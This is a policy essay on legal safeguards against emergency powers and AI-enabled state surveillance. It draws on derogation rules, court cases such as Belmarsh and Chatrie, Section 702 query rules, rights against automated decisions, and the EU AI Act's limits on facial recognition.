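The usual pattern for derogation (suspending rights) comes from Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The two articles differ slightly on which rights a state may suspend.

| Right | UN Covenant | European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Always in force | Always in force, except for deaths from lawful acts of war |
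| Freedom from torture, slavery and retroactive punishment | Always in force | Always in force |
| Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Always in force | A state may suspend it |
| Liberty and a fair trial | A state may suspend them | A state may suspend them |
| Privacy, speech, assembly and association | A state may suspend them | A state may suspend them |

The Covenant also protects everyone's recognition as a person before the law and forbids imprisonment for breaking a contract.

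The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) sets out three conditions for derogating from the other rights. There must be a war or a public emergency threatening the life of the nation, the measures must go no further than the crisis strictly requires, and they must respect the state's other duties under international law. The state must also tell the Council of Europe what it has done and why, which makes the derogation public, and report when the measures end.

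The second condition is that the measures must be necessary and proportionate. The Court asks whether ordinary law would have been enough, whether officials used the power for its stated purpose, whether a judge could check it, and whether it singled out one group without good reason. It applies the test more strictly as the danger fades. But it has never required an emergency to be temporary, and it accepted one in Northern Ireland for many years. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), an official reading of the Covenant, treats derogation as temporary. The Committee also holds that a state may never take away a prisoner's right to have a court rule on the detention.

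States may suspend nearly all of the liberties most exposed to AI. Cheap monitoring threatens privacy and assembly, and automated decisions about suspects threaten liberty and the right to a fair hearing. A government might not need to suspend privacy or assembly rights, because both treaties allow ordinary limits on them for reasons such as public safety. Freedom of thought might protect people from an AI system that infers their political opinions from their messages, but courts have hardly tested the idea.

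Privacy rights need exceptions, since health officials sometimes have to trace an infection and police sometimes have to find a kidnapper. It is more useful to make the right to challenge those exceptions in court absolute. The American Convention on Human Rights does this by protecting both a list of rights and the judicial guarantees needed to enforce them. Under such a rule, a government could collect location data during an epidemic, but it could not stop anyone from asking a judge whether the collection was lawful.

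### Which written rights change what governments do

The Soviet constitution of 1936 guaranteed freedom of speech, so writing a right down may not achieve anything. Chilton and Versteeg (2016), in *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, tested the effect of six political rights using data on 186 countries. Their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) extended the work to eight rights. They compared the rights in each constitution with separate measures of how the government behaved. Freer countries may simply write more rights into their constitutions, so the book also compares countries before and after they adopted a right, adjusting for many other differences between them.

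Chilton and Versteeg found no link between constitutional protection and better government practice for free speech, freedom from torture, freedom of movement, education or healthcare. They did find a link for freedom of religion, the right to unionise and the right to form political parties, all of which people exercise through organisations.

A union has members, dues and lawyers, and its staff notice at once when the government interferes. In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, a review of Chilton and Versteeg's book, Linos explains that organisations like this last because they give their members benefits that outsiders do not get. A group that campaigns against torture protects everyone, whether or not they join, so it has more trouble building a large membership. A written right gives an organisation's members a shared standard for judging who is at fault, which makes it easier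 to get them to protest. Chilton and Versteeg compare constitutional rights to speed bumps, which slow a government down, and quote a remark attributed to Henry Kissinger: "the illegal we do immediately, the unconstitutional takes a little longer."

A summary for Summary, Judgment argues that organised groups can use written rights even where judges are not independent, because leaders such as Vladimir Putin and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan like to appear to follow the constitution. This is encouraging for anyone drafting rules that a hostile leader may later inherit, though the summary claims only that it works some of the time.

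Chilton and Versteeg's classification of rights is open to question. Linos points out that newspapers defend free speech and hospitals defend the right to healthcare, but Chilton and Versteeg count both rights as individual because these organisations lack the members, means or motives of a union. With only eight rights in the comparison, reclassifying one or two could change the result. A country may also add union rights to its constitution just when its unions are growing strong, in which case the unions, rather than the constitution, would be protecting those rights. During the pandemic, Linos saw early signs that religious freedom and the right to unionise were suffering less than freedom of movement and the right to education. That fits the theory, but any government has a reason to restrict movement during a pandemic.

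Even so, the finding suggests a simple precaution. A right to privacy or to a fair hearing is stronger if unions, churches, bar associations and campaign groups can sue to enforce it without first finding a named victim. The law should also make these bodies hard to close, because a government that can dissolve them by decree, as Turkey's did with 1,500 civil groups, can remove the groups most likely to bring a case.

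### Who may sue, and what the court may see

Courts usually hear only people who can show that the government has harmed them, a requirement called standing. Harm from a tariff is easy to show. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and taxed imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Seven small businesses and 12 states sued, and they could point to what the tariffs cost them. But two of the businesses had sued in the wrong court, so the Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed on the day it ruled in favour of the others.

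Secret surveillance is much harder to challenge. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that a group of lawyers and journalists could not sue because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their messages. The European Court of Human Rights lets people challenge a secret surveillance law without proving that they were watched, if they could be among its targets and have no effective domestic remedy. Drafters should prefer the European rule, since AI will let governments watch many more people without their knowledge. A rich company can sometimes bring a case when individuals cannot, as Anthropic did in 2026 over its treatment by the Pentagon, but it will be defending its own interests.

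A person who gets into court may still not learn the case against them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British Parliament let the home secretary detain, without time limit, foreigners whom he suspected of terrorism but could not deport, usually because they might face torture at home. To permit this, Britain derogated from the right to liberty, the only one of the Council of Europe's 45 members to do so. Nine men, none of whom faced a criminal charge, challenged the law in the House of Lords in *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), which lawyers call the Belmarsh case after the London prison that held most of them.

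A special commission reviewed each detention and read secret evidence that the detainees could not see. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, observed that the government might suspect someone over heated remarks in a pub, and that a man who did not know the grounds could hardly explain them away. Britain used special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who may read the secret file but usually cannot discuss it with the detainee afterwards. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detainees must learn enough about the allegations to answer them. That rule is a sensible minimum for any statute, and it would also stop officials from relying on an AI risk score while keeping the facts behind it secret.

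### What judges were willing to question

*Restraining executive power* (2004), a commentary published the day after the Belmarsh ruling, records that eight of the nine judges found for the detainees and Lord Walker dissented. Only Lord Hoffmann rejected the government's claim that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading judgment, accepted the claim with some misgiving. He held that predicting what terrorists might do was a political judgment, and that the views of ministers and Parliament on it deserved great weight.

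The judges then asked whether the crisis strictly required these detentions, and the government's own evidence suggested that it did not. Nearly half of the terrorism suspects who interested the authorities were British citizens, whom the government had no power to detain indefinitely. Foreign suspects could leave prison whenever another country would take them, and one had gone to France. Another lived at home on bail with an electronic tag and telephoned a security company five times a day, which suggested that milder measures would work. The court could see all of this without secret intelligence, and it held that the detention power was disproportionate and discriminatory.

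French judges made a similar distinction after the Paris attacks of 2015. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, refused in January 2016 to suspend the state of emergency. In December it had said it would fully review whether each house arrest was justified, although in those first cases, brought by environmental activists, it upheld the orders based on unsigned intelligence notes. A few weeks after those rulings, it freed a man from house arrest. Police thought he had been photographing the home of someone connected with the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, but he had been on the phone to his wife near his mother's home. In February the Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, struck down a power to copy computer data during emergency searches without a judge's permission.

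In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three on 20 February 2026 that the emergency powers act does not authorise tariffs. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in a long list of powers. The majority noted that the list never mentions tariffs or duties, and that no president had found a power to tax in the act in nearly half a century. The act also covers exports, which the constitution forbids anyone to tax. The court decided the case on the meaning of the statute and did not ask whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were real emergencies. Chief Justice John Roberts claimed "no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs" (quoted in Padfield, 2026, *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling*).

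Roberts also warned that emergencies can serve as a pretext for taking power from Congress, and argued that presidents need clear authority for such sweeping measures even in an emergency. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the statute's words was enough to decide the case. A future court may therefore read another emergency statute more broadly. Congress could prevent this by passing a law stating that emergency statutes grant only the powers they name.

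Courts have occasionally rejected a government's claim that there was an emergency. In 1969 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Court did, found that Greece's military government had faced no emergency that justified its derogation. In 2021 the European Court found that Armenia had not shown that protests after an election threatened the life of the nation. National judges seldom do this, and in 1976 India's Supreme Court refused to examine claims of bad faith. A drafter should assume that judges will accept the declaration of emergency and should give them narrower questions to decide, such as whether a listed power covers the act or whether a milder measure would be enough.

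### The case for deference, and the reply

In the Belmarsh case, the British attorney general argued that courts should defer to ministers, who have the intelligence, answer to voters, and will take the blame if a bomb goes off. On this view, if ministers are responsible for assessing the threat, they should also choose the response. Posner and Vermeule make a similar case in *Terror in the Balance*, adding that judges are slow and that their usual methods are poorly suited to emergencies. The risks of error are also unequal, because people may die within weeks if a court wrongly frees a terrorist. Lord Bingham himself thought it would have been irresponsible for ministers not to err on the side of safety.

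Lord Bingham accepted part of the attorney general's argument. He held that the more political a decision is, the more respect courts should give it, but that whether the state may lock someone up without trial is a legal question for judges to answer. He also rejected the attorney general's contrast between courts and democratic institutions, because Parliament itself had told judges to check laws against human rights when it passed the Human Rights Act in 1998.

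Judicial deference works only if the government tells the truth. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court accepted the army's claim that military necessity justified removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Forty years later, a federal judge, Marilyn Patel, threw out Fred Korematsu's conviction after finding that the government had withheld evidence that contradicted the claim. Although judges cannot run a counterterrorism operation, they can order officials to produce reports that government lawyers left out.

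AI could strengthen the arguments both for and against judicial deference to government agencies. An agency might tell a judge that its model has weighed millions of signals that no court could follow, which would make deference seem more natural. But a model's output is easier to test than an official's hunch, because an independent expert can run the system again with different inputs. Courts can rely on such tests only if the law gives them access to the system and money for the expert.

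### Rulings that come late, and governments that ignore them

Court challenges often take years to win. Most of the Belmarsh detainees had spent three years in prison by the time of the ruling, and it did not release them, because British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The judges cancelled the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with human rights, but Parliament had to decide what to do next. Four days after the ruling, according to Hansard (2004), the official record of debates, a peer asked ministers what would happen to the detainees in the meantime.

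The power was due to lapse in March 2005 unless Parliament renewed it, and that deadline, together with the ruling, forced a decision. Parliament replaced detention with control orders, which could impose curfews and electronic tags on British citizens as well as foreigners. The orders were milder than detention for the nine men, but they ended the discrimination partly by restricting more people. If a drafter relies only on a right to equality, some governments are likely to respond this way.

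In the tariff case, a trade court ruled against the government in May 2025, but the government kept collecting the tariffs during the appeals. It had collected more than $200 billion by the time the Supreme Court ruled, just over a year after the first tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). Two of the French activists waited longer. *Article 15*, the European Court of Human Rights' online guide to its cases, dates the judgment on their home curfews to May 2024, more than eight years after the climate conference.

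French courts have a faster procedure. Anyone who alleges a serious and plainly unlawful violation of a basic freedom can ask an administrative judge for an urgent order, and the judge should rule within 48 hours. During the pandemic, the Council of State used this procedure to stop Paris police from watching the streets with drones and to lift general bans on religious services and demonstrations. Campaign groups, religious bodies and unions brought these cases, much as Chilton and Versteeg would predict.

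Drafters can also reduce the harm from court delays. A detention order could lapse after a few days unless a judge confirms it, so that delay would favour the prisoner. Disputed taxes could go into a separate account until the appeals end. Neither rule would suit every government power. A quarantine that lapsed because the courts were closed could spread disease, so the statute should also name judges who remain on duty throughout a crisis.

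Courts rely on governments to carry out their rulings, and governments can obey narrowly or not at all. After the tariff ruling, Trump ended the tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba but kept the emergency he had declared over Cuba, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That was lawful, since the court had not ruled on the emergency. In March 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to turn back planes taking Venezuelan men to a prison in El Salvador, but the planes continued. The first group was already in prison there when the Supreme Court held that the men had sued in the wrong court, but that people facing such removal must have notice and a chance to challenge it.

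In Turkey, other judges resisted the rulings. The Constitutional Court ruled in January 2018 that the authorities were unlawfully detaining two journalists, Mehmet Altan and Şahin Alpay, but the trial courts refused to free them. In December 2019 the European Court of Human Rights called for the immediate release of the philanthropist Osman Kavala, but Turkey kept him in prison, and a court sentenced him to life in 2022. Personal penalties for officials who ignore a ruling may help, unless the leader can pardon those officials. A ban on moving detainees out of the country while a case is open is more practical, because it gives pilots and guards a simple rule to follow before a judge gives any order.

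### New rights against automated decisions

Proposals for the AI period would add a right to a human decision, a right to reasons and a freedom from automated profiling, but a version of each is already law in at least one jurisdiction.

The European Union's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. Statutes can make exceptions if they include safeguards, weaker rules apply to the police, and EU law does not cover national security. The word "solely" also leaves a loophole, since an agency can have an employee approve automated decisions without reviewing them. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, when it held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision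 if the lender relies heavily on the score.

In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to reasons. An automated credit check had prevented an Austrian woman from getting a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose. France's Constitutional Council had gone further for public bodies in 2018, ruling that officials must be able to explain in detail how an algorithm reached a decision about a person. They also may not base such a decision solely on a system that changes its own rules without their control, which would prevent many machine-learning systems from making these decisions alone.

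The United States has no general right of this kind, so people rely on the constitutional right to due process. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the Houston teachers' union to go to trial over a secret algorithm that scored teachers and could lead to their dismissal. The school district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not check. Wisconsin's Supreme Court was less demanding in 2016. It let judges consider a risk score from a secret algorithm when sentencing Eric Loomis and other defendants, provided that the score did not decide the sentence and came with written warnings.

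Of the rights considered here, freedom from profiling has the oldest constitutional protection. Portugal's 1976 constitution, written two years after the end of a dictatorship, restricts the use of computers to process data about people's political views, religion or private life, and forbids giving each citizen a single national number. It now allows exceptions by law, so a parliamentary majority can weaken the protection. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped a Dutch system called SyRI, which combined government records to flag people who might commit benefit fraud. Civil rights groups brought the case, and the country's largest union federation joined them. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law violated the right to private life because nobody outside the government could check how the system chose whom to flag.

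In most of these cases, courts let governments keep using algorithms but required them to open the systems to scrutiny, which seems right. Requiring a person to approve every pension payment would cause delay and protect nobody, and human officials are often biased or inconsistent. The right to a human decision should apply when the state takes something away, such as a benefit, a licence or someone's freedom. The person deciding needs the authority to overrule the system and enough time to read the file. For the right to reasons, the statute should require the government to give the reasons that actually produced the result, because a language model can write a persuasive justification for almost any decision after the fact. It should also require the government to preserve the inputs so that a court can check those reasons.

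These are mostly individual rights, the kind that Chilton and Versteeg found gain least protection from being written down, so the power of unions and campaign groups to sue matters a great deal. Most also rest on ordinary statutes, which a simple majority can weaken, as Britain's did in 2025 when it relaxed the rule on automated decisions inherited from Europe. A constitution could entrench a few core rights and bar governments from suspending or restricting them in an emergency, starting with the rule that only a human judge may authorise keeping someone in prison.

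## Limiting surveillance when AI makes analysis cheap

Most surveillance law applies when officials collect information, such as by opening a letter, tapping a telephone or copying a hard drive. In testimony to the US Congress, Goitein (2026) recounts that Congress passed FISA in 1978 after revelations that agencies had spied on civil rights activists, anti-war protesters and political opponents. The act required officials to apply to a court before they listened. Legislators worried less about what happened to the recordings afterwards, because a person had to play them to learn what they contained.

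A shortage of people to carry out surveillance once protected the public more than most statutes did. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), a case about a GPS tracker that police had attached to a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Even East Germany's secret police, with about 91,000 full-time staff for 16 million people in 1989, had to choose whom to follow.

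### What it would cost to read everything

AI companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that each of 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, speaks 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens. Suppose also that a model reads a million tokens for $0.10.

340 million people × 21,000 tokens = 7.14 trillion tokens a day

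7.14 million batches of a million tokens × $0.10 = $714,000 a day

That is about $260 million a year, while the United States spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence. At 150 words a minute, the same job would take about 75 million people listening for eight hours a day.

*OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI now charges the assumed price for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest new model. *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* (CostBench, 2026) adds that customers pay half for work that can wait, and Google lists a similar discount for its own cheap model.

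| Model | Price per million tokens read | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, delayed processing | $0.05 | $357,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $714,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, delayed processing | $0.15 | $1.07 million |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.14 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $14.3 million |

These figures cover only the cost of having the model read the speech. Having it also write a 100-token note on every person would add little, about $17,000 a day at Luna's rate. A government would still have to record, transcribe and store the speech, and there is no public evidence that any government records everyone. But people already put much of their lives into emails and messages, which need no microphone or transcription. Analysis is therefore no longer the expensive part of surveillance, and a law that relies on it being expensive protects people very little.

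### False alarms, and who they matter to

When the people a government is looking for are rare, they are hard to find even if analysis is cheap. Suppose that 3,000 of the 340 million are planning terrorist attacks, and that the system flags all of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 3.4 million innocent people, and fewer than one in 1,100 of the people flagged would be planning an attack. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 113,000.

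A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's mistakes. Another filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people would then cut the innocent group to 34,000, and a third would cut it to 340. But the mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a novelist researching a bomb plot will look suspicious to every model that reads the same notes. Each extra filter also misses some real plotters.

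A system's flags are much more likely to be correct when a leader is looking for opponents, because opponents are common. The table assumes a system that finds 90 percent of its targets and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

| Looking for | People who fit | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist plotters | 3,000 | 2,700 | 3.4 million | 0.08% |
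| Critics of the government | 100 million | 90 million | 2.4 million | 97% |

Mass analysis is thus poor at finding terrorists but can effectively sort a population by political views. Accuracy standards would rule out using it to find terrorists but still allow political sorting, so the law also has to restrict what officials may look for.

### Collection

American courts long held that people lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company, such as bank records or the numbers they dial. The Supreme Court made an exception for location in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records, and the court ruled five to four that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant.

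That left open whether getting location data for shorter periods is a search, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. Police had no suspect after a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia, so they used a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to list the phones near the bank around the time of the robbery. The first list had 19 phones, including Okello Chatrie's. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that getting even a few hours of such data is a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

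The ruling requires a valid warrant but does not settle what makes a geofence warrant valid. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the majority left lower courts to decide whether the warrant in this case rested on probable cause and was specific enough. A geofence warrant covers everyone in an area, so one with similar wording could produce a list of everyone at a demonstration. Congress could limit the area, the time and the number of phones covered, allow these warrants only for serious crimes committed there, and make police delete the data of people they rule out. A total ban would make some crimes harder to solve, since geofence data gave the police their suspect in this robbery.

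Intelligence collection has looser limits. Section 702 lapsed in June, but collection under it continues. Agencies had an estimated 349,823 foreign targets under the section in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a note in the *Texas Law Review*, reports that all four appeals courts to consider the incidental collection of Americans' messages found it reasonable. Stricter limits will therefore have to come from Congress or apply after collection.

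### Purchase

An agency that needs a warrant to demand data may be able to buy it instead. Apps sell location and browsing records to data brokers, who resell them. A 1986 statute bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover brokers, so an agency can get the same records from them. In 2020 journalists found that US military contractors had obtained location data from a Muslim prayer app with tens of millions of users.

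Agencies have argued that they need no warrant for data that anyone can buy. *Chatrie* weakens that argument, because Kagan rejected the idea that companies may freely pass such data to the government. But police in that case compelled Google to hand over the data, and the ruling does not decide whether agencies need a warrant when a company sells it willingly. The privacy group EPIC warns that the government wants to combine purchased data with AI for mass surveillance of Americans. A model can now turn a broker's file of a billion map coordinates into a list of people who visited a particular clinic, mosque or party office, work that once required a team of analysts.

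The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have required a court order for such data however the agency obtained it. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. In November 2026, more than 25 civil society groups again asked Congress to close the gap. Opponents object that the Act would bar police from buying data that advertisers and foreign governments can still buy. That is a good reason to restrict brokers' sales as well, but the state should face the stricter rule in the meantime because, unlike an advertiser, it can arrest people.

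### Combining databases

A person's tax, health, immigration and benefit records reveal far more together than any one of them does alone. The US Privacy Act of 1974 was meant to prevent the government from compiling such records into secret files. Under the Act, an agency needs written consent to disclose a person's record unless an exception applies. It must also publish a notice of each system of records it keeps, and it needs a special legal basis to record how people exercise their freedom of speech or religion.

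The US Privacy Act has wide exceptions. An agency may share records for a "routine use" compatible with the reason it collected them, and it writes its own list of routine uses. Law enforcement and intelligence agencies can exempt many of their files. The act also covers only records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier, such as a number. That limit made sense for paper files, but an official can now ask a model to find "people who moved house after the protest" without typing a name, and the government could argue that the act does not apply.

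Damages are also hard to win. Two federal agencies compared their records on pilots and exposed the HIV status of Stanmore Cooper, who had concealed it to keep his licence. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that even if the agencies had deliberately broken the Privacy Act, he could not recover damages for emotional distress, the only harm he claimed. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another, and such a weak law gives people little means to resist. *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* (Bloch-Wehba, 2026) calls for wider coverage and independent oversight. Congress could start by extending the act to any record that officials can link to a person, and by setting a fixed sum in damages for each unlawful disclosure.

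Germany's Constitutional Court has gone further by treating combining data as an intrusion in itself. Police in the state of Hesse used Palantir software to search across their databases for links between people, places and events. Campaigners challenged the laws that allowed this in Hesse and Hamburg, and on 16 February 2023 the court held both unconstitutional. Although the police already held the data lawfully, the judges reasoned that automated analysis can produce new knowledge about a person, including someone who merely witnessed a crime, and so needs its own justification.

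The court set conditions on the software rather than banning it. The more data the police combine, and the more freely the system draws conclusions, the stronger their reason must be. For the most intrusive analysis, they need specific signs of danger to something as important as life or liberty. The legislature, not the police, must set the main limits on data and methods, and self-learning systems need special safeguards. Hesse could keep using its system under interim restrictions until it rewrote the law, which it did that summer. This approach suits AI better than the American one because the protection does not depend on how the police first got the data.

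### Querying data the government already holds

A query is a search of data the government already has. Before an analyst queries Section 702 data, the agency's rules require a foreign intelligence purpose, search terms that are not too broad, and a written justification. They do not require a judge's approval, even when the analyst searches for an American by name.

FBI staff have broken these rules in ways that affect political freedom. A court opinion released in 2023 disclosed searches for 133 people arrested around the racial justice protests of 2020 and for more than 19,000 donors to one congressional candidate. Congress responded in 2024 with a law requiring a supervisor or lawyer to approve searches for Americans and the Justice Department to audit them. By the FBI's own count, these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

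Part of the fall in the count may reflect uncounted searches rather than fewer searches. The Brennan Center reports that in August 2024, Justice Department overseers learned of an FBI "filtering" tool that let agents search for Americans without the searches being counted or tracked. Any cap or audit therefore needs to define a query by what the analyst learns, regardless of what the software calls it.

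A criminal case may settle whether these searches need a warrant. Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States, was boarding a flight to Turkey in September 2011 when agents arrested him on suspicion of trying to join a terrorist group. He pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence. Only afterwards did the government reveal that some of its evidence came from Section 702. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) follows the case through the courts:

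| Court | Collecting his messages | Searching them later |
|---|---|---|
| Federal appeals court, 2019 | Lawful without a warrant | A separate event, which must itself be reasonable |
| District court, early 2025 | Already decided | Generally needs a warrant, and these searches were unlawful |
| Surveillance court, 2024, in its yearly review | Lawful | No warrant needed, because the program's rules protect privacy enough |

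The appeals court compared the searches to opening a phone that police have lawfully seized, which requires a warrant. The district judge accepted that a warrant is unnecessary when it would obstruct urgent intelligence work, but found no such urgency in searches spread over many months. The judge still let the evidence against Hasbajrami stand because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith. Hasbajrami appealed again, and the civil liberties group ACLU (2026) says the court heard arguments on 28 April. No decision has been announced since.

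*Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* sides with the surveillance court. It argues that a phone may hold a person's whole life, whereas Section 702 data holds only messages to and from foreigners whom the agencies have chosen for intelligence reasons. This distinction holds for most people, but somebody with family abroad, or a reporter with foreign sources, may have years of intimate messages in the database. The comparison also overlooks that an official who wants to hurt an opponent needs to find only one damaging message.

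### What the searches are worth

The government has a strong case for Section 702 as a whole, but that case concerns the surveillance of foreigners, and the proposed warrant would apply only to searches for Americans. The government says that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, the summary of intelligence given to the president, relies on the program. Croner (2024), in *FISA Section 702's Challenging Passage to Reauthorization in 2023*, also counts the program among the most significant intelligence sources available to the agencies.

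There is less evidence that those searches are valuable. The federal privacy oversight board, which had access to classified files, concluded in 2023 that the agencies had not shown them to have "nearly as significant value" as the whole program. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) cites this finding in support of the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026, a bipartisan bill that would require a warrant for the searches, with an exception for urgent threats to life. The paper argues that when an American is involved in a threat, agents would probably have enough evidence to get a warrant.

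Intelligence officials object to a warrant rule because they often search for information about an American as the first step in assessing a tip, before they have probable cause, the evidence a warrant requires. The rule would prevent some of these early searches, and a few might have uncovered something. FBI Director Kash Patel told senators that agents could not work in real time if they had to seek warrants. Some of the officials' best examples involve victims, such as a company whose network foreign hackers have entered. The rule can allow these searches without a warrant if the victim consents.

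Urgent cases need a different exception. In a kidnapping, for example, agents should be able to search at once and apply to a judge within seven days, as FISA already allows for emergency wiretaps. If the judge refuses, they should have to delete the results and make no use of them. The exception should require a specific threat to life, since a general claim of national security would cover nearly every search.

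The workload is manageable if agents need a warrant only to read what a search finds. The FBI ran 7,413 searches in 2025, about 20 a day, and many searches find nothing. In April 2024 a warrant amendment failed in the House, 212 to 212. On the public evidence, the benefit of requiring a warrant probably outweighs the loss, though the most relevant evidence is classified. The requirement would protect only Americans, since agencies could still search for foreigners without a warrant.

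### Automated inference

Requiring a warrant for queries would do little to limit surveillance if software had already analysed and labelled every message. A modern search system can convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts an analyst's question the same way and returns the documents whose numbers are closest, so it can find a discussion of a strike even if nobody used the word "strike". A model must process the whole collection before anyone can search it this way.

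The surveillance court has decided that automated preparation of messages is not a query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains that in 2023 the NSA redefined "processing" to include any action by a machine to identify, label or organise messages, and exempted processing from the query rules. The exemption ends when the system shows information to a person or makes active use of it. The court approved this change, and in 2024 it approved a CIA tool that analyses Section 702 data as it arrives but returns results only when an analyst runs a query.

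There is a sensible argument for this distinction. People accept spam filters that scan their email because nobody reads the messages, and good sorting can mean that analysts see fewer irrelevant ones. The note proposes human observability as the test, with stricter rules applying once a system makes private information visible to somebody. But this lets officials choose any labels they like. A system could score every American in the database for hostility to the president, and no query would take place until somebody opened the list. Opening it would expose judgments about thousands of people but count as only one query in the official statistics.

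Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models are eroding the rules that protect Americans. The surveillance court may share some of this concern. According to The American Prospect (2026), the judge who renewed the Section 702 program in March 2026 also objected to tools agencies had built to help analysts process messages. The government had not published the ruling by early December. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of misusing Section 702 and breaking the law to conceal it.

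A better rule would treat scoring or labelling an identifiable person as a query, even if nobody looks at the result. Translation and the removal of duplicates could remain exempt. Agencies would need approval for each category of label, could not infer political views or religion, and would have to publish how many people their systems had assessed. A narrow exception might cover a foreign group whose violence is inseparable from its ideology, but an agency should have to define the group by its violence.

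### Europe's ban on live facial recognition

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, prohibits some inferences outright. Since February 2025, police may not use AI to sort people by political opinion or religion from their faces or other biometric data, or predict that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone. The act also bans real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, which mostly means cameras that match passing faces against a database. There are three exceptions:

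- a search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- a specific and imminent threat to life, or a real threat of a terrorist attack
- a search for a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state must first pass its own law to allow any of these uses, and a court or independent authority must approve each one. In an urgent case, police can start immediately if they apply for approval within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

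The largest gap is that the ban covers only "real-time" use. Police who run the same software on last week's recordings fall under milder rules, which let them seek approval up to 48 hours after starting and exempt the first identification of a suspect. Those milder rules are also delayed, because the act classes such systems as high-risk and EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone most high-risk obligations from August 2026 to December 2027. The ban on live use remains in force. The act does not apply to national security.

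Hungary shows why the legal distinction between live and recorded video matters. In March 2025 its parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended, although attendance was only a minor offence. More than 100,000 people marched in June anyway, and police said they would not penalise those who took part. Hungarian police send still images to a central institute for matching, so lawyers disagree about whether the system counts as real-time. A ban that covered both live and recorded video, with the same exceptions, would make that question irrelevant. It would slow investigators somewhat in ordinary cases, though they could still ask a judge for permission.

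### France's Olympic cameras

France tried a less intrusive technology and had difficulty ending the trial. A law of 19 May 2023 allowed algorithmic video surveillance at large sporting, cultural and festive events. The software alerted an operator when it detected any of eight things, including an abandoned bag, a weapon, a fire, a person on the ground and a dangerously dense crowd. It did not identify faces. The trial began before the 2024 Paris Olympics and was due to end on 31 March 2025.

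In January 2025, an independent committee reported mixed results from the trial. The software was fairly good at spotting people in forbidden areas and vehicles going the wrong way. It did less well at measuring crowds, and it often missed fires or mistook other things for them. It also mistook benches and cleaning equipment for abandoned objects. Of the 270 abandoned-object alerts the national railway received, 62 percent were false and only 21 were useful.

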